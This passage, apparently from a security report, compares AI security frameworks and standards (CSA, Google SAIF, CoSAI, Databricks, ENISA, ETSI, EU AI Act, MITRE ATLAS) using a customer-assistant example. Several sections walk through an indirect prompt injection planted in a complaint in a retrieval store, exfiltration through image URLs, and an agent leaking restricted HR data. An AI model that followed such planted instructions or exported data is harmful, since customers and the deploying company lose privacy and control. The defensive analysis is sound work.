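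Suppose the team behind the customer assistant installs a filter that checks what employees type and marks AIS-09, on input validation, as implemented. Complaints from the public bypass the filter because they reach the model through the retrieval store, so an instruction planted in a complaint still reaches the model. The specification of AIS-09 covers "input" in general and does not mention retrieved documents, so only a careful team would include them. Filling in the Identify cell for runtime data in the AI Defense Matrix would have prompted the team to look for this source of input.

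Bregkou sets out four steps for applying the matrix: identify the AI systems to protect, select controls according to the company's role, implement them, and check the result with the questionnaire. The alliance's guidance also has companies assign ownership once they have selected their controls, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The first step is the right one, but it identifies only whole systems, so a company can complete it by listing "customer assistant" without naming the retrieval store or the agent's credentials.

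The alliance also compares the AICM with other frameworks. For each of the AICM's 247 controls, the alliance judges whether the other framework leaves no gap, a partial gap or a full gap.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
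| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

This helps a company that already follows one of these frameworks see how much work the AICM would add. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern matters such as physical security, which that certification deliberately leaves to other standards. The matching looks generous in places. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves only five of the alliance's controls uncovered, which is surprising given how little it covers security. A broad ISO requirement apparently counts as covering several detailed controls.

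The comparison also runs in only one direction. In 2025 Catteddu announced reverse mappings, which would show what other standards contain that the AICM lacks, but Bregkou does not mention any in her description of the version 1.1 package. The mappings compare only documents, so a company with no gap on paper may still have an unprotected retrieval store.

A crosswalk on the AI Defense Matrix website matches each of the matrix's eight asset classes with two of the alliance's domains. It pairs runtime data, for example, with the domains on data and privacy and on application security. Zeltser and Yu list only the primary domains, however, and half of the 18 domains do not appear beside any AI asset. The missing ones include the domain on incident management and Logging and Monitoring, which has the controls on recording a model's inputs and outputs. A company that used the crosswalk to protect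 its retrieval store would therefore find the controls on filtering but not the ones on logs, which show when a filter has failed.

A company can fix this in its own copy of the spreadsheet by adding a column for assets and repeating each control for every asset the control should protect. AIS-09 would then have one row for typed questions and another for retrieved complaints, and the second row would still be blank.

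## Component maps from Google, CoSAI and Databricks

Drawing the assistant and tracing its inputs is one way to notice that complaints reach the model through the retrieval store. Google and Databricks both publish general diagrams of this kind, which show an AI system as a pipeline in which someone collects data, trains a model on it, runs the model on servers and builds an application that sends it requests. Both companies attach risks to parts of the pipeline and controls to the risks, so a reader can look up what might go wrong in a given part. This is difficult with the AI Controls Matrix, which is organized as rows of controls.

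### Google's four layers

Google's map is part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). *SAIF risk map components* defines twelve components in four layers. The table's last column places the customer assistant on the map, assuming the company rents its model.

| Layer | Component | What it covers | In the customer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources | Databases, websites and other origins of training data | The provider's sources |
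| Data | Data filtering and processing | Cleaning, labelling and transforming data | The provider's work |
| Data | Training data | The final selection that the model learns from | The provider's datasets |
| Infrastructure | Model frameworks and code | The code that defines the model, and the software that trains and runs it | The provider's code |
| Infrastructure | Training, tuning and evaluation | Teaching the model, adapting it to a task and testing it | The provider's work |
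| Infrastructure | Data and model storage | Stored training data and, separately, stored models | The provider's storage |
| Infrastructure | Model serving | The systems and process that make the model available | The provider's servers |
| Model | The model | Code and weights together | The rented model |
| Model | Input handling | Filters on what reaches the model | The filter on questions |
| Model | Output handling | Filters on what the model produces | The filter on answers |
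| Application | Application | The product that uses the model | The assistant |
| Application | Agent | A service or second model that the application calls for a task | The service that updates customer records |

The provider controls eight of the twelve components, so the company can only ask questions about them. The word "agent" may also mislead. The assistant is an AI agent in the usual sense, but on Google's map it is the application, and the agent is the service it calls. Google notes that people sometimes call the application an agent too.

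Some of the definitions cover assets that a company might forget. Model storage includes checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. A thief who copies a late checkpoint has a nearly finished model, even if the company guards the final file well. The model consists of code as well as weights, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in the code that defines the network's structure. According to Google's *Risks*, such a backdoor can survive full retraining.

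None of the twelve components is a retrieval store, since the data layer covers only data for training. The extension in Google's *Focus on Agents* fills this gap by dividing an agent into four parts:

- Application and perception: the software that collects the user's request and other inputs, and combines them with the system prompt.
- Reasoning core: the model or models that plan what to do.
- Orchestration: the agent's memory, its tools, the documents it retrieves and any auxiliary models, such as a safety classifier.
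- Response rendering: the step that formats the answer for display.

The last part is a less obvious place for an attack. Suppose the line in the complaint form is an instruction for the assistant to add an image to its summary and put a customer's details in the image's web address. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. The assistant hasn't emailed anyone or changed a record, so a control on its tools wouldn't catch the leak.

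### Data poisoning from entry to mitigation

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks. For each one, Google marks the components where the risk can enter the system ("introduced"), where somebody may notice or encounter it ("exposed") and where an organisation can reduce it ("mitigated").

Data poisoning can happen at any stage of the training data's life. An attacker might alter a public website before a model developer copies it, or an insider might slip bad examples into the tuning data. Researchers have shown that poisoning popular public sources costs very little.

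A developer can first notice data poisoning while filtering the data or training and evaluating the model. After that, the poisoning shows only in the finished model's wrong or malicious results. If the poisoning planted a backdoor, those results may appear only when someone uses the trigger.

Google mitigates poisoning early in development, by cleaning the data, restricting access to it, and checking that nobody has altered the data or the model. A developer who first discovers the poisoning in the finished model has therefore passed the stages where these measures apply. That leaves a general incident response control, which Google's *Controls* describes only as managing the response to AI security and privacy incidents.

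The planted complaint takes a different path. Google defines data poisoning as tampering with data for training or retraining, which excludes the retrieval store. Its agent extension calls data poisoning the main risk to retrieved documents but draws no path for it, so the company that runs the assistant would have to draw one. The attack enters through the complaint form and becomes visible when the assistant starts to list every customer. The company can reduce it at the form, in the retrieval store, at the filter before the model and in the assistant's permissions. It controls all four, unlike the places where someone could poison the provider's training data.

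### Creators and consumers

Google assigns each risk to the parties that can mitigate it. *Model creators* train or develop models, for themselves or for others. *Model consumers* use models to build products and applications. The company with the assistant is a consumer, and it would also become a creator if it fine-tuned a model on its own data.

| Who can mitigate | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creators only | Data poisoning, unauthorised training data, tampering with the model's source, excessive handling of user data |
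| Both | Theft of the model, tampering with its deployment, prompt injection, evasion, disclosure of sensitive data, inference of sensitive data |
| Consumers only | Denial of service, reverse engineering of the model, insecure integrated components, insecure output, rogue actions |

The split between creators and consumers is easy to understand, but some of the assignments are doubtful. Google assigns the risk of excessive data handling to creators alone, yet its real-world example is a consumer, Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after finding that private source code had leaked through prompts. In its list of controls, Google assigns the matching control, user data management, to both creators and consumers.

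In reverse engineering, an attacker queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers. Google makes consumers responsible for preventing it, and they can limit how many requests each user sends. But an attacker can also buy access directly from the provider, so the provider needs limits too and presumably has to count itself as a consumer of its own model.

A company that stores a model also takes on some of the model creator's duties. Google lists five specific controls against data poisoning, and consumers who store models share responsibility for four of them with creators: inventories, access controls, integrity checks and secure tooling. Only creators are responsible for the fifth, cleaning the training data.

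### CoSAI's eight roles

In September 2025, Google donated SAIF data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open (*Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). The donation included the CoSAI Risk Map, which the coalition has undertaken to update and expand. Four workstreams now build on it, according to CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*.

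CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) describes the eight roles now in the risk map. The company in the table uses a rented model through another firm's AI platform.

| Role | What it does | In the customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains, evaluates and tunes models | The firm that trained the model |
| Data provider | Supplies data for training, evaluation or use | Sellers of training data |
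| AI platform provider | Supplies computing and platform services | The firm that owns the servers |
| AI model serving | Runs and secures the software that delivers the model's answers | The firm that runs the AI platform |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supplies orchestration software and safety controls on tools | The maker of the agent software |
| Application developer | Builds the product around the model | The company's development team |
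| AI system governance | Sets security rules and checks compliance | The company's security chief or risk committee |
| AI system users | Use the product and report problems | The staff |

Three of these roles, the two for platforms and the one for agent software, fall between Google's creator and consumer. The consumer role is split into three, which separates the people who write the application from those who set its rules.

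CoSAI illustrates the division of responsibility with a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is responsible for filters and for the chatbot's access to the database. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and running the incident response. A company that built its own assistant would have both the developer's and the deployer's duties, which include most of the measures that could have prevented the leak.

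CoSAI's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but it does not always follow this. For the most autonomous agents, it has the provider of the agent software share accountability with the application developer. For retrieved documents, it names the customer if the customer runs everything on rented infrastructure, and the application developer if the whole product is a rented service. For a managed platform, the entry is "Shared". The customer assistant runs on a managed platform, so its owner would have to settle who is accountable in a contract. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law.

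### Databricks and its thirteenth component

Databricks sells a platform for storing and analysing data and building AI on it. Version 2.0 of its AI Security Framework (DASF), from February 2025, had 12 components, 62 risks and 67 controls. The agent extension by Databricks (2026) brings version 3.0 to 13 components, 97 risks and 73 controls.

The original twelve components follow a model through data operations, model operations, deployment and serving, and the underlying platform. The thirteenth, Agentic AI, accounts for all 35 new risks. Databricks divides it into three parts. The agent's core has 15 risks, which concern its memory, planning and interactions with other agents. The other two parts cover servers and clients of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and have ten risks each. More than half of the new risks therefore concern MCP, but that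 share reflects how finely Databricks divided the standard more than how dangerous it is.

*Agentic AI Security*, by Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues, lists three conditions that together make an agent dangerous: it can reach private data, it processes untrusted input, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Databricks gives a related example of an agent that only reads data, where the third condition is instead the lack of a human check.

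In the example, an internal agent has a tool for sales figures, which everyone may see, and a restricted tool for HR data. An employee without HR access asks for a summary of revenue trends, with context on how executive pay affects margins. The agent chooses to query both tools and includes the restricted pay data in its summary. The data leaks without anyone exploiting a bug, because the agent uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer.

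| Condition | In the example | Databricks controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent holds both tools for everyone it serves | DASF 5 and 57 (access control), 58 (filters and masking), 64 (limits on models and agents) |
| No human check | The agent queries both tools without a pause | DASF 62 (network segmentation), 66 (human approval) |
| Untrusted input | The question determines which tools the agent uses | DASF 37 (logs for monitoring), 54 (guardrails), 73 (registered prompts) |

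Databricks argues that removing any one condition is enough, but the controls are not equally strong. If the agent works with the employee's own permissions, the HR tool returns nothing, however the employee phrases the question. Human approval works as long as the reviewer is attentive, and Veuve and colleagues warn that too many requests will overwhelm reviewers. The input controls are the weakest here because the question is an ordinary one. DASF 73 checks the system prompt, which the employee did not change, and DASF 37 records the breach without preventing it.

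For the planted complaint, the controls rank in the reverse order of strength from the HR example. The attack falls under "intent breaking and goal manipulation" (risk 13.6), and also under "memory poisoning" (13.1) if the assistant saves a note based on the complaint. The employee who asks for a summary of complaints may well have the right to see every customer, so limiting the assistant to the employee's permissions wouldn't stop the export. Requiring a person to approve the export might stop it, as might a network rule that blocks unknown destinations.

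Of the nine controls in the table, only DASF 73 is among the six that version 3.0 added. Veuve and colleagues list eight controls for agents in their announcement, all with numbers from version 2.0. Agents introduce many new risks, but most of the defences are familiar measures, such as narrow permissions and isolation, that companies now have to apply to software that chooses its own actions. This gives some support to NIST's view that AI security should build on existing programmes.

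### Things and stages of work

Both maps mix things that someone holds, such as a dataset, with stages of work, such as cleaning a dataset. The table sorts the components into these two groups by their definitions, although a few could fit in either.

| Kind | Google | Databricks |
|---|---|---|
| Thing | Data sources, training data, frameworks and code, storage, the model, application, agent | Raw data, datasets, catalogue, algorithms, models, serving infrastructure and inference requests, inference responses, agentic AI |
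| Stage of work | Data filtering and processing; training, tuning and evaluation; model serving | Data preparation, evaluation, model management, MLOps |
| Protection | Input handling, output handling | Platform security |

The catalogue is a central register of data, models, tools and agents, and MLOps is the routine work of retraining and monitoring models.

The difference affects how a company makes an inventory. It can count its datasets and check that each has an owner and a backup. For a stage such as "data preparation", it can only ask who does the work, which software they use and who may change that software. Recovery also differs, because a company can restore a dataset from a backup but has to repeat a stage with clean inputs.

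Including stages on a map is useful because some attacks leave no altered file behind. If someone changes the script that labels the training data, the original data and the script's storage location may look unchanged. A list of assets might include the script as one program among thousands, but a component named "data filtering and processing" prompts someone to check what that component does. Zeltser and Yu divide this work among several rows of the AI Defense Matrix, so no single row prompts the same check.

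Google's filters are a third kind because they are controls, as Google acknowledges for input handling. A company without a filter might skip that part of the map, and the old gateway row of the AI Defense Matrix had the same problem.

### Maps drawn by vendors

Google and Databricks sell products for the parts of the system they map, so a reader may reasonably suspect that the maps favour those products. Databricks' *Security framework for AI agents* calls DASF "vendor-agnostic" but, on the same page, presents the company's Unity Catalog and Unity AI Gateway as the way to achieve agent security. The DASF spreadsheet also matches controls with features of the Databricks platform. Google Cloud describes the SAIF controls as technology-agnostic while offering guidance on implementing them with its own services.

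Neither company requires the use of its own products, and Databricks also maps its risks and controls to outside standards such as those of MITRE, OWASP and NIST. Any bias is more likely to be in what the maps emphasise. One of Databricks's thirteen components is a catalogue, which is also one of its main products. Google trains large models, and seven of its twelve components concern producing and running one. A small firm that rents a model and connects it to its email would find most of its risks in one layer and an extension.

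People outside the two companies use the maps. Zeltser and Yu credit SAIF with covering all eight rows of the AI Defense Matrix. That looks generous, because they mostly cite broad principles such as securing the AI pipeline, and Google's twelve components don't include AI-generated code.

The US government is the most prominent user of DASF. Megas and colleagues cite its control numbers throughout the Secure column of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), and say that such references informed their notes and proposed priorities. This suggests that NIST's drafters found the Databricks catalogue useful beyond the company's own platform. The citations don't show that the controls work, and they are often too loose to act on. For the map of network traffic (ID.AM-03), Megas and colleagues cite 22 controls, a third of the 67 then in the catalogue, without saying which matter most. For the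 hardware inventory (ID.AM-01), they cite six controls alongside a statement that standard practices apply.

The draft also predates the agent extension. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, NIST used DASF 2.0, so a company that follows the references will find the older controls on access and isolation but none of the 35 risks that Databricks has since listed for agents.

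## European approaches: ENISA's asset list and the ETSI baseline standard

Google and Databricks wrote their maps largely for companies that build on AI services. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, listed the assets of an AI system in detail but did not require anyone to protect them. ETSI, a European standards organisation, later set duties for companies without listing the assets.

ENISA published its asset list in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The report is mainly of historical interest now, because ENISA had in mind models that classify images or make predictions. But its division of the subject into cybersecurity for AI, AI in support of cybersecurity, and malicious use of AI has lasted, and is close to the Secure, Defend and Thwart areas that NIST drafted five years later.

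### ENISA's 72 assets

ENISA defines an asset broadly, as anything of value that needs protection, and an annex lists 72 of them in six categories.

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labelled data, training data, validation data |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, model parameters, trained models |
| Actors | 8 | Data scientists, data brokers, cloud providers, end users |
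| Processes | 13 | Data collection, labelling, model tuning, model maintenance |
| Environment and tools | 16 | Processors, software libraries, operating systems, monitoring tools |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, data governance policies, model architecture, the business model |

Many entries overlap. A company's finished model could count as a "model", a "trained model" and a "tuned model", with its weights listed again as "model parameters". An inventory with one line per entry would therefore include the same file several times.

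Some of the fine distinctions are useful, however, because a single entry for "data" would hide some risks. For example, developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, so an attacker who tampers with it can cut training short and spoil the model without touching the training data.

ENISA drew the list from a diagram of an AI system's life in twelve phases:

1. Define the business goal.
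2. Ingest data.
3. Explore the data.
4. Pre-process the data.
5. Select features, the properties of the data that the model will use.
6. Select or build a model.
7. Train it.
8. Tune it.
9. Adapt an existing model to a new task (transfer learning).
10. Deploy the model.
11. Maintain it.
12. Assess what it has done for the business.

Each asset belongs to one or more phases. Processors, for instance, belong to all of them, while labelled data belongs only to pre-processing. Nine of the twelve phases come before deployment, so a company that rents its model would find little in the list about its own work.

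ENISA also set out to identify who owns each asset and expected the diagram to help, but the annex gives only a definition and a phase for each asset.

### People and processes as assets

Yu's Cyber Defense Matrix also has a row for people, but ENISA's list includes outside companies, such as cloud providers and data brokers, and activities, such as labelling. ENISA reasons that many parties handle data before it reaches a model, and that people's experience, knowledge and culture can cause unintended harm, such as bias.

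One of ENISA's 74 threats is that a model may lack useful data. A data owner may withhold data because it is a business secret or because the owner doesn't see its value, or an inexperienced engineer may leave data out. The model then gives worse results, even though nobody has broken into the system. An inventory of files and servers would not prompt a company to consider this threat.

The drawback is that the list confuses the things a company protects with the people who protect them. A company can back up a dataset or patch a server, but with a data broker it can only choose carefully and write a good contract. In the example above, the data owner and the engineer cause the harm, so listing them as assets at risk is odd. Data scientists fit better, since an attacker might well try to steal their passwords or bribe them.

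### What the list lacks for language models and agents

ENISA's asset list has no entry for prompts, an agent's memory or an agent's credentials. The actors in it are all people or companies, so an assistant that updates customer records under its own account doesn't fit any of them.

ENISA's closest entry to a retrieval store is "data indexes", structures that hold part of a dataset in a form that software can search quickly. ENISA places these in the early phases, when a team gathers and prepares data. The retrieval store is used after deployment, which is when the planted complaint would reach the customer assistant. ENISA also assumes, in a footnote, that the data sources are already secure, but the assistant's source is its weak point because anyone can submit a complaint.

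ENISA acknowledged that asset mapping would take time to mature, but it doesn't seem to have replaced the 2020 list. ENISA's *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, written with the European Commission's research centre, covers one industry. ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) is a three-layer guide to existing good practice. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI?*, ENISA produced it partly because the 2020 report and a follow-up on machine learning algorithms did not cover the whole life of an AI system or its infrastructure. ENISA (2025) published an opinion paper in which its own advisory group asked for a practical guide to securing AI systems.

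The agency's latest work is mostly about how attackers and defenders use AI. In July, ENISA (2026) issued recommendations on threats that move at machine speed. Its annual threat report, summarised in Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*, describes criminals and state-backed groups adding AI to their methods, often in a supporting role. ENISA will also help build a secure platform for testing AI as a cybersecurity tool, under an EU action plan described in The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*.

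### From a British code to a European standard

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based its standard on British work. The UK government consulted on a draft code in 2024, and its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, with 80 percent in favour of the plan. The government published the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It had intended from the start to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

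ETSI published a technical specification that April, with 13 principles and 72 provisions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported. National standards bodies then approved it as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which keeps most of the British wording. The 13 principles follow the life of a system:

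| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. | 26 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect the assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. | 31 |
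| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities. | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. | 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. | 2 |

### Five roles

ETSI assigns the provisions to five groups, which it calls stakeholders. It also notes where a role may match one in the EU AI Act.

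| Role | Who it covers | In the customer assistant | AI Act role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those who create or adapt a model or system | The firm that trained the model, and the company's development team | Can be providers |
| System operators | Those who deploy or maintain a system in their infrastructure | The company | Can be deployers, or providers if they change the system |
| Data custodians | Those who control data permissions and integrity, or set policies for data use | The company for customer records, the model's maker for training data | None given |
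| End-users | Employees and consumers who use the system | The staff | None given |
| Affected entities | People and technologies that the system affects without their using it | The customers | None given |

As written, ETSI's definition covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems, presumably a slip for "indirectly affected". The British code has the same wording. The last row of the table gives the apparent intended meaning.

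ETSI's "developer" role covers both the firm that trained the model and the team that wrote the assistant's software, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance separates model providers from application providers. One ETSI provision requires developers to release checksums for the model components they share. The company's team has no model components to share, but it has to work out for itself that the provision doesn't apply to it.

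The ETSI baseline standard gives cloud providers no role of their own and only recommends that contracts with them support compliance. A later ETSI specification, TS 104 033, fills part of this gap. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it requires platforms that host AI to protect models and datasets in storage, in transit and during processing, and to isolate customers who share AI processors from one another.

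### The duties on assets

Principle 5 has seven provisions, paraphrased closely here. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Provision | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | Developers, data custodians, system operators | *Shall* maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how these depend on and connect to one another. |
| 5.2.1-2 | Developers, data custodians, system operators | *Shall* have processes and tools to track, authenticate, control versions of and secure their assets. |
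| 5.2.1-3 | System operators | *Shall* tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems. |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | System operators | *Should* ensure that they can restore a known good state. |
| 5.2.1-4 | Developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users | *Shall* keep unauthorised people away from sensitive data, for example the datasets used in training and testing. |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, data custodians, system operators | *Shall* check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model, as far as they have access to them, and again when they revise the model after user feedback or continuous learning. |
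| 5.2.1-4.2 | Developers | *Shall* put proportionate protections in place where training data or model weights could be confidential. |

The ETSI standard does not define "asset". It mentions models, datasets, prompts, weights, APIs and training pipelines in various places, but a company has to compile the list itself. Two companies could therefore both claim a "comprehensive" inventory even if one listed three items and the other three hundred.

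The most useful part of the first provision covers dependencies and connections. A team that records these for the assistant has to write down the path of the planted complaint, from the public complaint form to the retrieval store and then to the model, which can reach the customer records. The AI Defense Matrix would also lead the team to the complaint form, through its Identify cell for runtime data, but it has no instruction to trace the whole chain.

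The sanitisation duty is less helpful here because it applies when somebody designs or revises a model, while complaints arrive every day. The standard also requires developers and system operators to limit a system's permissions to what its function requires and to assess the risk of granting them. This is probably the standard's most important provision for an agent.

### How "shall" and "should" fall

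Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement ("shall") and 23 contain only recommendations ("should"). Developers and system operators each have requirements in a little over 30 provisions, data custodians in five, end-users in one, and affected entities in none. Developers also have more recommendation-only provisions, 18 compared with 11 for system operators. These counts overlap because many provisions apply to more than one role.

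All six provisions on the supply chain contain requirements. Recommendations are more common where the work is harder to specify. They make up four of the five provisions on human responsibility, four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring.

ETSI sometimes requires one step of a security measure but only recommends the next. System operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs. The company could therefore record the export of its whole customer list, never look at the record, and still comply. It must also have a recovery plan that accounts for attacks on AI, but the ability to restore a clean version is optional.

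ETSI recommends that developers log changes to system prompts. Another provision requires them to keep an audit trail that covers how they manage prompts over time, so it is unclear how much of the log is optional.

### A long list without duties, or duties without a list

ENISA's list and ETSI's standard both happen to have 72 entries, but they serve different purposes. If the company with the assistant worked through ENISA's list, it would find assets it had probably forgotten, such as its data governance policies. But its inventory would still lack prompts, and nobody would be required to act on what it found. Under ETSI's standard, the company would have specific duties and someone accountable for them, but it could overlook an asset and never find out.

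General duties also stay applicable for longer than lists of assets. "Maintain a comprehensive inventory" covers an agent's credentials as well as it covers a dataset, whereas an itemised list from 2020 can't include things that hardly anyone used at the time. However, a general duty gives an assessor little to check an inventory against. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI has been working on a conformity assessment specification, TS 104 216. The specification could reduce this problem if it includes examples of the assets that assessors should expect.

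A company can combine the two approaches by using a current list, such as the eight rows of the AI Defense Matrix, to fill in the inventory that ETSI requires. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are attempting something similar in a single document, the draft standard prEN 18282. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a clause on identifying assets relevant to cybersecurity and a normative annex (one that forms part of the requirements) of about two pages on AI-specific assets.

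### Legal standing and the EU AI Act

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards, but it is voluntary for companies. It can still spread through contracts, because an organisation that follows it has to vet its outside providers and should make sure they follow it too.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the EU's binding rule, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection is not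 listed by name, though a planted instruction is arguably an input that causes a model to make mistakes.

Following ETSI's standard does not establish compliance with this article. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard, prEN 18282, at the European Commission's request to support Article 15(5). If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will have a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities will initially assume that its system meets the requirement.

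The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. It treats each of the Act's five problems at some length, usually with separate entries for preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. It covers threats to generative AI in a single short clause. Where a technique is not feasible, providers may use an alternative if they justify the alternative in their documentation.

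The standard isn't finished. The public enquiry in Germany ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the mid-2026 catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's draft listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. In that case, any comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

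The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. If CEN and CENELEC keep to their schedule, providers will have almost eleven months with the standard before the first date.

The customer assistant probably isn't high-risk, since it answers staff questions and updates records. Article 15(5) would then not apply to it, and the company could choose whether to follow either standard.

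## Taxonomies of attacks, and the attempt to map them onto assets

The EU AI Act requires measures against data poisoning and several other attacks, but a company has to work out for itself which of its assets each attack threatens. The more detailed lists of attacks from NIST, MITRE and OWASP leave the same gap. Zeltser and Yu tried to fill it with a crosswalk that places the entries of several such lists in the eight rows of the AI Defense Matrix.

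### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP sort their entries

NIST's list is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

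*Adversarial Machine Learning (NIST)*, a summary on a teaching site, gives the main values. The stage is training or deployment, and the objective concerns availability, integrity or privacy. White-box attackers know the model's internals, black-box attackers do not, and grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. The complaint with a planted instruction would be a deployment-stage attack on privacy by a black-box attacker whose only capability is submitting a form. A tester could reproduce the attack from that description, but the description omits the retrieval store and the customer records.

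NIST's 2025 edition lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive AI, and adds misuse for generative AI. The new draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, according to NIST's announcement (2026). Vassilev said in a presentation that the first index, added in 2025, lets other documents refer to individual attacks and lets companies build products that check compliance.

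MITRE sorts the entries in ATLAS by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point) and technique (how). The July release had 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Each technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "Demonstrated" ones in a red-team exercise or a realistic demonstration, and "Realized" ones in a real incident.

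OWASP publishes two top-ten lists, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. Both rank risks, including some that don't require an attacker. For example, a model can produce misinformation, ninth on the first list, without anyone having tampered with it. OWASP's larger guide, the AI Exchange, sorts threats by whether they arise during development, through the model's input, or elsewhere while the system runs.

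### Finding the asset in an attack

The planted complaint involves at least six ATLAS techniques. "RAG" in their names stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding documents from a retrieval store to a model's input.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Maturity | Asset involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker learns that the assistant reads complaints. | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (T0064) | Demonstrated | Public documents about the assistant |
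| The attacker writes the instruction. | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) | Realized | None |
| The attacker submits the complaint. | RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Demonstrated | Retrieval store |
| The model follows the instruction. | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Demonstrated | Model and system prompt |
| The assistant looks up every customer. | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | Demonstrated | The agent's credentials |
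| The customer list appears in the output. | LLM Data Leakage (T0057) | Demonstrated | Customer records |

The first three columns follow ATLAS, but the last does not, because ATLAS techniques have no asset field. They do have a platform field, which covers predictive, generative and agentic AI as well as ordinary enterprise systems. A reader can often infer the asset from a technique's description. The closest ATLAS comes to an asset list is the six variants of AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010), which cover hardware, software, data, models, container registries and agent tools.

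The maturity ratings also need some care. MITRE added a filter for separating emerging threats from mature ones (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A company that used it to address only techniques rated "Realized" would skip five of the six steps in the table.

MITRE's companion knowledge base of defences, D3FEND, can record assets by linking an attack to the "artifacts" it touches, which are digital objects such as files or accounts. But its entries for *LLM Data Leakage*, *Extract LLM System Prompt* and *Cost Harvesting* have no such links, and MITRE invites readers to contribute them.

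None of these ways of sorting attacks includes an owner. The stage of an attack gives a hint, since a company that rents its model can't prevent someone from poisoning the provider's training data. The stage doesn't help with the planted complaint, because several companies and teams may run a deployed system together.

### Prompt injection in two rows

The May 2026 crosswalk covered eight frameworks, including ATLAS, the AI Exchange and both OWASP top tens. Zeltser's article for SANS gives the number as nine, so he and Yu have revised the crosswalk since then, and they may also have corrected some of the entries discussed here.

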